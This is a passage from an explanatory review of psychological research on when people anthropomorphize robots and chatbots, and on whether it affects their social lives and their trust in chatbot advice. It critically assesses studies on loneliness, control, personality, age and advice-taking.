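Experiments on robots have reached opposite conclusions about loneliness. Guingrich and Graziano cite a 2013 experiment by Eyssel and Reich in which people who wrote about a time they had felt lonely then anthropomorphized a robot more. Ten years later in China, Jianning Dang and Li Liu found that people who felt socially connected anthropomorphized robots more. Hedrih (2023) describes their three studies in *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots*.

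In the first study, Dang and Liu divided 299 participants into three groups. They asked one group to think about times when they had felt connected to other people and another to think about times when they had felt disconnected. The third was a control group. Everyone then watched a short video of a man knocking over a robot, and rated how far the robot could think, feel pain or have free will. The connected group gave the highest ratings. The disconnected group gave about the same ratings as the control group, although under the original theory they should have given the highest. The result held after the researchers adjusted for good mood.

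This result is a problem for the theory, because the procedure closely resembles the one Bartz and colleagues used. Both teams asked people to dwell on a warm relationship, but afterwards people saw less of a mind in a machine in one study and more in the other. The machines may account for some of the difference. People who have just been thinking about friends may feel sorry for a robot that somebody has knocked over, and sympathy could raise their ratings of how much pain it feels. They are unlikely to feel sorry for Clocky. The studies also took place in different countries and used different comparison groups.

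Dang and Liu's own explanation is that feeling connected makes people more interested in all social contact, including contact with robots. Their second study showed 200 people pictures and descriptions of two robots, a receptionist called Xiaody and a companion called Lovot. The results were consistent with connectedness raising interest in interacting with robots, and that interest raising anthropomorphism. In the third study, they manipulated this interest. They had people agree or disagree with statements about interacting with robots, then falsely told them that their interest in it was high or low. Those told their interest was high saw more human qualities in both robots.

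That last study is the most useful because it assigned the motive that is supposed to make people see a mind. But participants who had just learned that they were keen to meet robots may also have felt that they should rate them generously. None of the participants met a robot.

If Dang and Liu are right, both lonely and well-connected people may see a mind in a machine, but only when they want contact at that moment. This would explain Bartz and colleagues' finding about attachment anxiety, and why general questionnaires about loneliness give such inconsistent results. But the idea came after most of these findings, so it needed to be tested on new data.

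### Three weeks with Replika

Guingrich and Graziano provided one, using real conversations with a real chatbot. They recruited 183 adults online and randomly assigned each to one of two daily tasks for 21 days. One group chatted by text with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, for at least ten minutes a day on any subject. The other group played the *New York Times* word games Wordle, Connections and the Mini Crossword for the same length of time. Participants uploaded time-stamped screenshots as proof, and on average they did the task on 6.6 days out of seven. They answered surveys on days 1, 7, 14 and 21. The analysis covers the 155 people who finished, 78 of them in the Replika group.

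On day 1, before participants knew which task they would get, they answered two questionnaires. The first was a standard 20-item loneliness scale, which measured how often they had feelings such as "I lack companionship". The second had three items and covered whether they wanted or needed someone to talk to, support, or company *right now*. A person can score high on either one and low on the other. For example, a man with a large family might rarely feel lonely but want company when he is stuck alone in a hotel.

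In the later surveys, participants rated the chatbot or the games on 22 items covering feeling, thinking, consciousness and human likeness. They also rated how harmful or helpful the daily task had been for their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends. The researchers used those harm and benefit ratings to calculate a "magnitude" score, the distance from the neutral midpoint, so a person who called Replika very helpful would get the same score as one who called it very harmful.

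The table gives the main correlations. Except in the last row, the researchers averaged the later ratings over days 7, 14 and 21.

| Correlation between | Replika group | Word-game group |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness on day 1 and later anthropomorphism | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Wanting company on day 1 and later anthropomorphism | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Anthropomorphism and size of the reported social effect | 0.52 | 0.33 |
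| Anthropomorphism and how helpful the effect was, on day 21 | 0.71 | 0.16 |

People who wanted company more tended to see more of a mind in Replika (a correlation of 0.40), but how lonely people were at the outset was almost unrelated to it (0.03). Very roughly, a correlation of 0.40 means that about 63 of every 100 people in the upper half for wanting company would also be in the upper half for anthropomorphism, compared with 37 of every 100 in the lower half. With only 78 people, the true value of that correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6, and the trial can't rule out a modest link with loneliness. But a gap this wide between the two correlations is unlikely to be chance.

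Some people choose high numbers on every questionnaire, which would make them seem both to want company and to see minds everywhere. If that explained the correlation of 0.40, a similar one should have appeared among the people rating Wordle, but it didn't, even though they gave the word games some humanlike qualities. The order of events is also clear, since participants reported wanting company before they used the chatbot.

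Guingrich and Graziano explain the difference by noting that chronic loneliness often makes people wary. Someone who has felt isolated for years may distrust others and have little wish to approach them, and so may not look for a mind in a chatbot. The researchers think the older experiments that worked may have done so by making people want company. However, they had predicted that loneliness would matter too, so they came up with the explanation about wariness after seeing the data.

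Wanting company may also lead to anthropomorphism by changing what people talk about. Nobody told participants what to discuss, so those who wanted company may have confided in Replika while others made small talk. Ibrahim and colleagues found that other models showed more humanlike behaviour in conversations about friendship than in practical ones. People who wanted company may therefore have seen more of a mind in Replika because they drew more humanlike replies from it, and anyone else reading those replies might have reacted in the same way. The researchers collected conversations from participants who agreed to share them, which could be used to test this explanation.

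### What the chatbot did to people's social lives

Because participants were randomly assigned, the trial could test the effects of Replika itself, and the researchers detected no effect on most measures. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (an 18-item scale about belonging, friendships and family) or how much they thought their daily task had affected their relationships.

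The groups did differ in how much they wanted company. On day 7 the Replika group averaged 1.95 on the five-point scale and the word-game group 1.46, and the gap was almost the same on day 14. By day 21 there was no significant difference. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a rise in the desire to connect with other people, but the three items don't mention people, and somebody who wants "someone to talk to right now" may have Replika in mind. The puzzles may also have taken the other group's minds off company. Since the researchers compared the groups on five measures at several points, a temporary difference on one measure is only weak evidence of an effect.

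They also checked whether the chatbot affected vulnerable people more. They divided the Replika group into 31 more vulnerable and 47 less vulnerable people, based on loneliness, self-esteem, neuroticism, social health and the number of mental health conditions. The two subgroups reported social effects of similar size. With so few people, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference, and it could not have detected a serious harm that affects one user in a thousand.

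Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. In the Replika group, 14 (22%) had kept using the chatbot after day 21, compared with 40 (62%) in the word-game group who had kept playing. At the time of the survey, six were still talking to Replika and 26 were still playing the games.

This is good evidence that most people do not get hooked on a companion chatbot within a few weeks. It is much weaker evidence about the users who cause concern. The participants were paid volunteers who had not sought out a companion, whereas Ruth chose Milo. Wordle was also a demanding comparison, because a new puzzle appears every day and millions of people already play it out of habit. The follow-up measured whether people carried on, which can be harmless and is different from being unable to settle until Milo answers.

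### Does seeing a mind carry the effect?

Guingrich and Graziano go further and propose that wanting company leads people to anthropomorphize the chatbot, and that anthropomorphizing it makes the chatbot affect their relationships with other people. Anthropomorphism would then be the mediator. They reason that people who see a mind in a chatbot use the same social habits with it as with friends, so whatever they practise with the chatbot carries over.

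Their statistical model seems to support this. It estimates the link from wanting company to anthropomorphism at 0.54, and the link from anthropomorphism to the size of the reported effect at 0.30. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.16, more than half of the total association of 0.29 between wanting company and reported effect. The rest of the association was not statistically significant.

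The first link is fairly solid, for the reasons given above. The second is much weaker. The researchers measured anthropomorphism and social effects in the same surveys, so the figures can't show which came first. A participant's general liking for Replika might also have led her both to rate it lively and responsive, two qualities on the anthropomorphism scale, and to say that it was good for her relationships.

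A further doubt comes from the word-game group, where the estimated link from anthropomorphism to reported social effect was 0.31, almost the same as the 0.30 for Replika. It is unlikely that people carried social habits over from a crossword to their families. More probably, some of them gave strong answers to any question about the task, and some people in the Replika group would have done the same. The mediation model fails for the word games only because wanting company did not predict how much people anthropomorphized them.

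On day 21, people who saw more of a mind in Replika were much more likely to call it helpful, with a correlation of 0.71. There was no comparable correlation in the group that played word games. Seeing a mind in the chatbot was therefore linked mostly with benefits, as participants saw them. The researchers nevertheless suggest in their abstract that the finding may be cause for concern. Users can be wrong about what is good for them, but anthropomorphism did not predict any improvement or decline in their social health.

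On average, people who used Replika reported no more social effect than people who played word games, and their social health didn't change. The mediation model therefore explains only why some users reported larger effects on their relationships than others did. It doesn't establish whether Replika actually had those effects, which friends or relatives could have helped to determine.

The researchers also looked for the best predictors of anthropomorphism among 29 facts about each of the 78 people in the Replika group. One method kept 20 of these facts, which together accounted for 75% of the variation. A high figure is easy to get with so few people. Even 29 sets of random numbers would explain about 38% of the variation, on average. The 75% figure is adjusted for the number of predictors kept, but not for the search that selected them. Some details of the model also look suspicious, such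 as the result that people who began the trial believing that AI can feel went on to see *less* of a mind in Replika than others did.

A more cautious method, which shrinks weak predictors towards zero, kept six and accounted for 35%. Both methods kept wanting company as a predictor, and the researchers treat this as support for its importance. But its coefficient in the cautious model was only 0.03, compared with 0.25 for a positive personal attitude to AI. People who already like the idea of AI may be readier to see a mind in Replika, whether or not they want company. The exploratory model is weak evidence either way. The correlation of 0.40 is better evidence because the researchers predicted it and registered the prediction beforehand.

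### The need for control

The evidence for a need for control looks stronger in one respect, because several experiments varied it directly, and most of them concerned machines. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues published the main set in 2010 as *Making sense by making sentient*. They first asked people how often their computers malfunctioned and how much the computers seemed to have minds. People who reported more malfunctions attributed more of a mind to their computers. Breakdowns may make people look for a motive, or people who already think of their computer as having a will of its own may remember more of its malfunctions.

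In three further studies, participants saw more of a mind in gadgets and robots that behaved unpredictably than in predictable ones. In one of these, participants judged the gadgets in a brain scanner, and the unpredictable ones produced more activity in regions that people use to think about other people's minds. Chicago Booth quotes Epley's conclusion that seeing a mind in a thing "may not be mere metaphor." The scans make it less likely that participants were only choosing colourful words on a questionnaire. But those regions may also become active for other reasons, and activity there does not show that a person believes a gadget has a mind.

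These results have a simpler explanation that involves no wish for control. People are unpredictable, so an unpredictable alarm clock may just seem more like a person. Another experiment in the set tested this by showing all participants videos of a robot but offering only some of them money for predicting what it would do. Those offered money rated the robot as more humanlike. The robot was equally erratic for everyone, so its behaviour can't explain the difference. The money may also have made people watch more closely, and that alone might have led them to notice more humanlike details. Still, this is the best single piece of evidence that the motive has an effect of its own.

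Other researchers found similar results with very different objects. Waytz describes a study in which people watched marbles moved by an electromagnet. Those who controlled the magnet rarely spoke of the marbles as having intentions, while those who didn't control it did so significantly more often. In another study, people who expected to interact with an unpredictable robot anthropomorphized it more than people who expected a predictable one. In a third, participants who watched a video of two dogs saw more human qualities in the one that moved less predictably, and people who generally like to be in control saw more of these qualities in both dogs. In a series of games for money with an unknown partner, people were also more inclined to think they were playing against a being with intentions when the game went badly for them.

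The large study by Xiao and colleagues, which found little link between loneliness and anthropomorphism, provides independent support for a link with control. Its 885 participants rated how controllable each gadget seemed, and the less controllable it seemed, the more they anthropomorphized it. Many anthropomorphism ratings were at the bottom of the scale, but they varied enough to reveal this link, so low ratings can't fully explain the null result for loneliness. The comparison somewhat favors control, though, because the questions about control concerned the same gadgets that people were anthropomorphizing, and answers about the same object tend to be correlated.

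Seeing a mind in something also seems to give people the sense of control they wanted. Waytz and colleagues showed participants short films of moving shapes, a puppy, a mobile alarm clock and a humanoid robot, and asked them to describe two of the four as if they were human and the other two objectively. Participants felt better able to understand and predict the two they had humanised. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* infers from such findings that uncertainty may prompt anthropomorphism, which may in turn reduce the feeling of uncertainty.

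People can feel that they understand a machine without understanding it. Waytz asks whether people would be more likely to beat a chess computer if they thought of it as a person, and leaves the question open. If Ruth attributes Milo's curt replies to annoyance, she may never look for the software update that caused them.

### Would the same thing happen with a chatbot?

None of these experiments on control used a language-model chatbot. *A Mind in Intelligent Personal Assistants* comes closest, because it studies voice assistants on phones and smart speakers. It treats anthropomorphism as a way to satisfy the wish for control, and it measures that satisfaction by how competent users feel with the assistant. It examines what people may get from seeing a mind in the assistant, but it can't show what leads them to see one because it doesn't vary how predictable the assistant is.

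*Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a paper on human-robot interaction, predicts that people will anthropomorphize a machine more when they feel anxious about what it will do and when it matters to them to predict it. A tenant waiting for a chatbot to say whether she can fight an eviction meets both conditions, so by this reasoning she should see more of a mind in it than a man asking for a limerick, who meets neither. She also stands to lose more by taking bad advice.

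Chatbots are often unpredictable in the way that should matter, since they may answer the same question differently on two occasions. But a chatbot, unlike Clocky, also holds a conversation, and that is largely why it seems humanlike. In the ten-country study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, conversation flow was the feature that people mentioned most. An erratic reply might make a user wonder what the chatbot is thinking, or it might break the flow and remind her that she is talking to a program. An experimenter could separate the two effects by using the design that worked for the robot. Everyone would read the same replies, but only half would earn money for guessing what the chatbot will write next.

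## Do personality, age or knowledge of AI matter?

The wish for company or control can come and go within an afternoon, but personality, age and knowledge of AI change slowly. If they determined who sees a mind in a chatbot, a company or a clinician could identify likely anthropomorphizers in advance. The obvious trait to test first is a general tendency to anthropomorphize. Ruth talks to her car and thanks the cash machine. Do those habits predict how she will respond to Milo?

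### From cars and cash machines to chatbots

A general tendency to anthropomorphize may predict how close someone will feel to a chatbot. Folk, Heine and Dunn (2025) found that people with a stronger tendency felt more socially connected after interacting with a chatbot, as Fabes and colleagues report. The title of Folk and colleagues' paper claims only that such differences "help explain" social connection to AI companions. A study of this kind could support little more than that, because researchers can't randomly assign a lifelong habit. People who anthropomorphize more may also be warmer or more inclined to give high ratings, and either could raise their scores for connection.

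Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, looked for similar links among 985 Americans and found no significant ones. They were mainly studying how people react when a language model uses the dialect or slang of their own group, so they recruited Black Americans who speak African American English and LGBTQ+ people who use Queer slang. Everyone filled in the IDAQ, the questionnaire about the minds of fish, the wind and robots. Participants then watched two videos, each under a minute long, and got ten hard questions about each one, such as what colour watch a woman was wearing. For each question, a simulated language model gave the start of an answer ("Of course, I think it's..."), and participants chose whether to use its answer or work it out alone.

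People's IDAQ scores did not significantly predict how often they accepted the suggestions, how much they trusted the system, or how connected they felt with it. The correlations with trust ranged from 0.03 to 0.15. With nearly 500 people, a correlation of 0.15 would ordinarily be significant before any correction for multiple tests, so there may well be a weak link with trust, which would account for about 2% of the variation in trust.

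These two results are compatible, because a conversation gives people something to feel connected to and twenty one-line suggestions about two short videos do not. The IDAQ may also be too general, since someone who thinks the ocean has intentions needn't think software does. In Folk's student survey, only the question about robot consciousness significantly accounted for the cultural gap in enthusiasm for chatbots.

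### Children and teenagers

Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warns that AI is affecting how children learn to tell people from objects. In *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn*, Kitson (2026) reports that the evidence includes interviews with parents who say their children firmly believe there is somebody inside the phone or computer. Parents see much that researchers miss, but they remember striking remarks better than dull ones. A child who thinks there is a person in the phone may also be reasoning sensibly, since most of the voices she has heard from phones belonged to people.

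*Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025) studied young children who made up stories with a chatbot, with a parent, and with both together. The researchers then asked how far the children thought the chatbot had humanlike abilities such as seeing, hearing, knowing, feeling or deciding, and compared the answers with the children's brain activity. Belief that the chatbot could perceive was related to activity in the right dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region people use when thinking about other minds, but the relationship depended on who was taking part in the story. This effect was medium to large and held after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

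The researchers usefully separated the abilities, because a single total score would hide the difference between crediting a chatbot with hearing and crediting it with sadness. A chatbot with a microphone does hear, in a limited sense, so a child who says it can hear has understood something about it. Saying that it can feel sad assumes much more. The brain data suggest that the children's answers were more than a way of talking, but don't show that the belief harmed them.

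*Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a systematic review, finds that all three factors in Epley and colleagues' theory apply to children. Humanlike personas bring to mind what children know about people, friendly companionship meets their desire for contact, and help that adapts to them engages their wish to understand and control. The review also identifies a fourth factor outside the theory. But in one study it covers, children felt comfortable with chatbots because they found them "unbiased, nonjudgmental, accessible", which sounds more like a reason to prefer a machine than a sign of mistaking it for a person. The review also describes children who know they are talking to a machine and play along.

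The age at which these beliefs change is still unclear. Fabes and colleagues call the developmental research thin, yet they too assume that a young child lacks the concepts needed to recognise a chatbot as a statistical system. But many adults would struggle to explain what a statistical system is.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) sorts Reddit posts about over-reliance on companion chatbots into themes. One theme, found in 1,553 posts across 45 forums, concerns chatbots as support that is always available and anonymous, with little risk of being judged. Another concerns teenagers' heightened vulnerability to attachment. The posts are good evidence of what over-reliance is like for people who write about it. To show that teenagers are *more* vulnerable than adults, researchers would need the same measure from both groups, including from people with no over-reliance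 to report.

### Companion forums and older adults

*Anthropomorphism in AI Companion Communities* (Mubashir, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) compared teenagers with adults on anthropomorphism, but not on harm, using public posts from three popular Reddit communities about AI companions. Adults anthropomorphized chatbots more than teenagers did, and women more than men. Posts expressing positive emotion, particularly joy, tended to be more anthropomorphic and neutral posts less so, and both patterns were stronger in adults. The researchers conclude that the tendency to anthropomorphize chatbots may be spread more broadly across ages than people had expected.

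This finding challenges the assumption that young people are most at risk of seeing a mind in a chatbot. But forum posts are an imperfect measure of that, because an adult who writes that her companion was sweet may see no more of a mind in it than a teenager who posts only to complain about an update.

The people who post are also unusual. According to *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), which maps Reddit communities by age and coping style, users of AI-companion forums are younger, more often male and more emotionally avoidant than users of forums about human relationships. If women need a stronger bond with a chatbot than men do before they join a forum with many young men, women in the forum would seem more prone to anthropomorphize, even if women and men in general were alike. The same bias could distort comparisons between adults and teenagers.

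Other evidence on gender supports that caution. Men and women gave similar ratings in the ten-country study, and Fabes and colleagues note that gender differences in trust in AI are small and inconsistent in large international surveys.

Older adults often appear on lists of susceptible users, including the one in Mubashir and colleagues' introduction. *CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) tests this fairly directly. The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 2,240 conversations between a simulated user and a chatbot. In most of them, the chatbot showed a particular companionship behaviour, such as validating the user's feelings or claiming a personal bond. In the rest, it behaved neutrally, pointed out that it was an AI, or dismissed the user's feelings. A representative sample of 628 Americans rated the chatbots from the transcripts, and then 3,646 people in the United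 States, Britain, India and Nigeria did the same.

Older raters generally found the chatbots more humanlike than younger raters did. But companionship behaviours put older raters off more, making the chatbot seem less likable, less trustworthy and less humanlike. Women reacted against these behaviours more than men did, roughly the opposite of what the forum study would suggest.

These ratings don't fit well with the idea that older people are easily won over by a chatbot that professes affection, but the participants were reading somebody else's conversation. When Ibrahim and colleagues had people talk to Gemini themselves, the version that showed more empathy and talked about its feelings seemed more humanlike. Someone might dislike reading that a chatbot missed a stranger and still be glad to hear that it missed them. We also can't learn much from the ratings about isolated 85-year-olds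 who have never filled in an online survey. It is reasonable to worry that they are vulnerable to chatbots, but that vulnerability still needs to be measured.

### Personality and autistic traits

Research on personality has mostly measured closeness to a chatbot, which people can feel without believing that it has a mind. Huang and Lan (2025), in *Personality Meets the Machine*, studied Chinese users of companion apps and found that neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and unstable moods) and openness (which covers imagination and curiosity) affected how intimate the relationship felt. People high in either trait reported closer bonds, according to *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots* (Petrova, 2025). The survey covered 103 people at one point in time and scored intimacy on trust, attachment, self-disclosure, rapport and addiction.

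None of those five is a belief about the chatbot's mind. Huang and Lan also interviewed eight of the users who reported more intimacy, who often attributed feelings to the chatbot while knowing that it had no consciousness. Open users treated the exchange as a kind of play. Anxious users valued a companion that responded the same way every time. This last finding fits poorly with the experiments on control, in which people saw more of a mind in machines that behaved unpredictably. An anxious person may become close to a chatbot because it lacks the moods of a human friend.

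*Theory of Mind and Social Anxiety in Emotional Attachment to AI Chatbots*, a study of autistic traits by Suriano, Fabio and Plebe, has the same problem. They surveyed 286 Italians aged 18 to 35 who used ChatGPT at least once a week, recruiting them through WhatsApp, word of mouth and social media. Participants completed a 50-item questionnaire on autistic traits, which vary across the whole population, and a short scale of social anxiety. They also took a test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel, in which they looked at 36 photographs of people's eyes and chose the emotion each expressed. The researchers measured attachment with a marketing scale about affection for brands, replacing the brand with ChatGPT.

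| Correlation with attachment to ChatGPT | |
|---|---|
| Autistic traits | 0.18 |
| Reading emotions from eyes | −0.20 |
| Social anxiety | 0.03 |

People with more autistic traits were slightly more attached to ChatGPT. They also tended to do worse on the eyes test, and people who did worse on it were slightly more attached. In the researchers' statistical model, the eyes test accounts for about 30% of the link between autistic traits and attachment (0.052 out of 0.176), while social anxiety doesn't account for a significant share. The researchers suggest that text is easier to deal with than a face, so a chatbot is less demanding for people who find faces hard to read. If that is right, these people may like ChatGPT because it differs from a person.

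Several limitations weaken this result. The survey took place at one time, so it can't show that difficulty in reading emotions leads to attachment, and psychologists dispute how well the eyes test measures theory of mind. The attachment scores also don't match the description of the scale. Twelve items rated from 1 to 7 can't total less than 12, but the lowest reported score is 9. Whatever the explanation, attachment was low, since an average total of about 22 across twelve items implies a typical answer just under 2, where 1 means "strongly disagree". The study also measured autistic traits in a general sample, most of whom would have scored well below the usual clinical cutoff, so it provides little evidence about how autistic people respond to chatbots.

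### Knowledge and experience

Fabes and colleagues write that users who understand chatbots as statistical language models respond differently from those who think of them as conscious. That is plausible, but the study they cite for it is about robots and dates from 2008, so it can't have tested whether learning how today's chatbots work makes people less inclined to see a mind in them.

In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, AI researchers thought it less likely than the public did that any AI system had subjective experience. Technical knowledge may have lowered the researchers' estimate, or people who were already sceptical may be more likely to enter the field. In a randomized experiment by Chen and colleagues, a short video on how language models work did not lower people's ratings, though a few minutes of explanation gives people far less knowledge than an expert has.

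People can use a chatbot often without understanding how it works. Ruth could talk to Milo every night for years without learning how it produces a sentence. The table shows conflicting findings on chatbot use. Its last row comes from *Chatbots as social companions* (2023), which compares people who use companion chatbots with people who don't.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| More and less frequent users of ChatGPT (Colombatto and Fleming) | Frequent users were more likely to call it conscious |
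| Heavy and light users of AI in ten countries (Schimmelpfennig and colleagues) | No significant difference in how humanlike they found a chatbot |
| Frequent and infrequent users reading transcripts (Anthis and colleagues) | Frequent users found the chatbots more humanlike |
| Users and non-users of companion chatbots (*Chatbots as social companions*) | Users attributed more human likeness and consciousness |

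Self-selection could produce this whole pattern even if using a chatbot never changed anyone's view of it. For example, 100 people who readily see a mind in a chatbot and 100 who don't might all try one. If 50 of the first group and 20 of the second enjoy it enough to become regular users, a survey would find that 71% of regular users (50 of 70) see a mind in the chatbot, compared with 38% of the others (50 of 130), even though nobody's view had changed.

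The same process can also hide a difference. Many people use a chatbot all day because their job involves writing code or emails, whether or not they think it has a mind. The link between use and anthropomorphism will be weak or absent in a sample with many of these people, and strong in a sample of people who use chatbots for company. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) compares heavy users of ChatGPT with heavy users of the companion app Replika, and finds that the Replika users saw AI more positively.

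Testing whether experience itself changes people's views requires controlling who gets it. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, 52 people chatted with a chatbot as they would with a friend for several days, and also journaled for a comparison period. On the five-point Godspeed scales, they rated the chatbot's anthropomorphism at an average of 3.20 after the friendly chats and 2.98 after journaling, which was not a significant difference. Their ratings of how alive it seemed rose significantly, from 3.00 to 3.28.

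A few days of friendly chat probably make a chatbot seem slightly more alive and slightly more human, but 52 people are too few to measure such small effects precisely. The difference was just large enough to be statistically significant on the "alive" scale and just too small on the "human" scale. Because the two differences were nearly the same size and the scales overlap, this isn't good evidence that friendly chat affects one and not the other. If the effect is that small, self-selection could explain much of what the surveys found.

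### Is there a typical anthropomorphizer?

Researchers have mostly studied these traits one or two at a time and measured different outcomes, so any figure for how much the traits explain together is partly guesswork. The available figures are low. In the Italian study, autistic traits, emotion reading and social anxiety together account for between 5% and 6% of the variation in attachment to ChatGPT, as calculated from the published correlations. The IDAQ accounted for at most 2% of the variation in trust.

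In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, the more cautious exploratory model explained a higher share, 35%, of the variation in how much of a mind people saw in Replika. But that model is based on few people and relies heavily on a positive attitude to AI, which is closer to an opinion of the product than to a personality trait. Wanting company, the better-supported predictor in the same trial, can change from one week to the next.

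If a company used the three Italian measures to flag the 10% of its users who seemed most likely to become attached, about 19 of every 100 people it flagged would actually be among the most attached 10%, compared with 10 of every 100 picked at random. This estimate assumes that the scores roughly follow bell curves. The improvement over chance might justify further research on these groups, but the company would be wrong about roughly four in five of the people it flagged.

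Age and gender would be no more useful, because the differences change direction with the research method. Women anthropomorphized chatbots more than men did in the forums and about as much in the ten-country study, but they reacted more coolly to companionship behaviour in the transcripts. A company that warned only teenagers and pensioners would also miss people in their late forties, who appear to have given the most humanlike ratings of any age group in the ten-country study.

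## Do people who see a chatbot as humanlike take its advice more?

In a study of 410 Americans, people who thought a chatbot was intelligent took its advice more often, but those who thought it could feel did not, and may even have taken it slightly less often. This doesn't fit the usual warning about humanlike chatbots. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), for example, calls humanlike language the most fundamental feature of a model that can lead people to rely on it too much.

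The same paper also treats reliance as a decision that depends on how likely the chatbot seems to be right, how confident people are in their own answer, and how bad a mistake would be. Suppose Milo tells Ruth that her landlord can't keep her deposit. Milo's warm voice should lead her to act on this only if it changes one of those judgments, for example by making Milo sound as if it knows the law. Her belief that Milo can feel hurt gives her no obvious reason to think its advice is right, though she might follow it to avoid offending Milo.

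### Forty questions about countries

*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) compared people's beliefs about ChatGPT's mind with their willingness to follow its advice. Each participant answered 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw which country ChatGPT had supposedly chosen and could change their own choice. The advice came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, so the researchers knew how accurate it was.

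The advice conflicted with a participant's first answer on 38.57% of questions, or about 15 of the 40. Participants changed their answer in 58.30% of those cases, or about nine times each on average. This rate varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 37 percentage points, which suggests that many participants nearly always changed their answer and many others hardly ever did.

How often people take advice also depends on the task. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, people made visual judgments and then received advice from another person or a computer algorithm. They changed only 29.51% of the answers that conflicted with the advice. People may be surer of what they have seen than of facts such as the population of Colombia.

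Changing nine answers made almost no difference to people's scores on the population quiz, which rose from 62.70% before the advice to 63.08% after it, a gain of about a seventh of one question. Each question asked which of two countries had more people, so when a participant and the advice disagreed, one of them had to be right. The advice was about as accurate (62.48%) as the participants, so each change was about as likely to spoil a right answer as to correct a wrong one. The study measures how willing people were to follow advice but can't show whether following it harmed them.

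### Believing that it thinks and believing that it feels

Participants also rated how conscious ChatGPT was, from 1 to 100. About 43% chose the lowest point, and half chose 6 or less. Those who gave higher ratings tended to change slightly fewer answers (a correlation of −0.10, accounting for 1% of the variation).

That correlation is barely statistically significant, and the researchers had planned to stop at 200 participants but recruited more when the first results were inconclusive. This makes an ordinary significance test less reliable, so they also compared how well different hypotheses fitted the data. The results were about 50 times more likely if consciousness ratings were unrelated to advice-taking than if the two rose together. There was no good evidence of a negative relationship either, so the safest reading is that people who thought ChatGPT was conscious were no more inclined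 to take its advice.

Participants then rated ChatGPT on 20 more specific capacities. Ten concerned intelligence, such as planning and memory, and ten concerned experience, such as fear and happiness. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. When Colombatto and colleagues used both ratings to predict advice-taking, the coefficient was 0.31 for intelligence and −1.04 for experience.

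Among people who saw little or no feeling in ChatGPT, each extra point they gave its intelligence went with a 0.31 percentage point rise in the share of conflicting answers they changed. Someone who rated its intelligence at 84 rather than 59 would change about 8 percentage points more of them, or roughly one extra answer out of 15. The researchers call this a strong relationship. The evidence that it exists is strong, but its size is modest compared with the differences between people who nearly always gave way and people who hardly ever did.

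The much larger coefficient for experience, −1.04, is misleading. The model lets each rating's influence depend on the other, so −1.04 appears to describe people who gave ChatGPT no credit for intelligence, and few participants did that. For someone who gave it average credit for intelligence, the published figures imply a coefficient of roughly −0.45. An experience rating 19 points higher, a typical difference between participants, would then go with 0.5 to 2 fewer changed answers. The range is wide because the paper rounds the relevant figure to 0.01.

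Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional machine as volatile or biased, and so doubt its facts. This is plausible for a geography quiz, but they add that emotional capacities might matter more for advice about relationships or mental health. Someone might well want relationship advice from a chatbot they think knows what heartbreak is like.

The study didn't assign these beliefs to participants, so it can't show that the beliefs changed anyone's behaviour. A person who knows little geography might be impressed by ChatGPT and also follow its advice often. The quiz doesn't seem to have affected the ratings much, because people rated ChatGPT's intelligence and experience about the same whether they did so before or after the quiz.

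The more often people used companion apps such as Replika, the more conscious they thought ChatGPT was, but the less they followed its advice. If the relationship is linear, a daily user of these apps would change about two fewer answers than someone who had never used one, assuming both used other AI systems equally often. We can infer little from this about whether people would follow advice from a companion they had chosen, because the advice came from ChatGPT and participants had no conversation with it.

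### What people report and what they do

At the end of the study, participants reported how much they trusted ChatGPT's advice on the quiz and in general. The correlations show that a questionnaire could have led to a different conclusion.

| | Correlation with believing ChatGPT is conscious | Correlation with following its advice |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in its advice on the quiz | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| Trust in its advice in general | 0.25 | 0.41 |
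| Following its advice | −0.10 | |

People who thought ChatGPT was conscious reported more trust in it generally, but they didn't follow its advice more. Stated trust was still informative, since people who reported more of it tended to follow the advice more. But a habit of choosing high numbers on rating scales could alone link stated trust with belief in consciousness. The quiz avoids this problem because participants had to decide whether to give up their own answers. This also makes the link between intelligence ratings and advice-taking more convincing.

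Colombatto and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Kulms and Kopp in which a humanlike agent affected the trust people reported more than the trust they showed in their behaviour. Their behaviour depended more on how accurate the agent's advice was.

### Making a chatbot more humanlike

After the ten-country survey, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested whether changing the chatbot changes people's behaviour. Their experiment had 2,400 participants, 400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. They varied two aspects of a GPT-4o chatbot independently, which produced four versions, and told everyone that they were talking to a language model.

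The chatbot varied in presentation and sociability. The humanlike version had a name, such as Alex, and a human emoji, wrote casually, and varied the length and speed of its replies. The plain version had a robot emoji and a neutral, consistent style. The sociable version expressed empathy and warmth, asked personal follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the less sociable version kept to facts and tasks.

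People rated the chatbot 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale when it was humanlike in both respects than when it was plain in both. Either change alone produced about half that increase. But people did not find the chatbot significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious.

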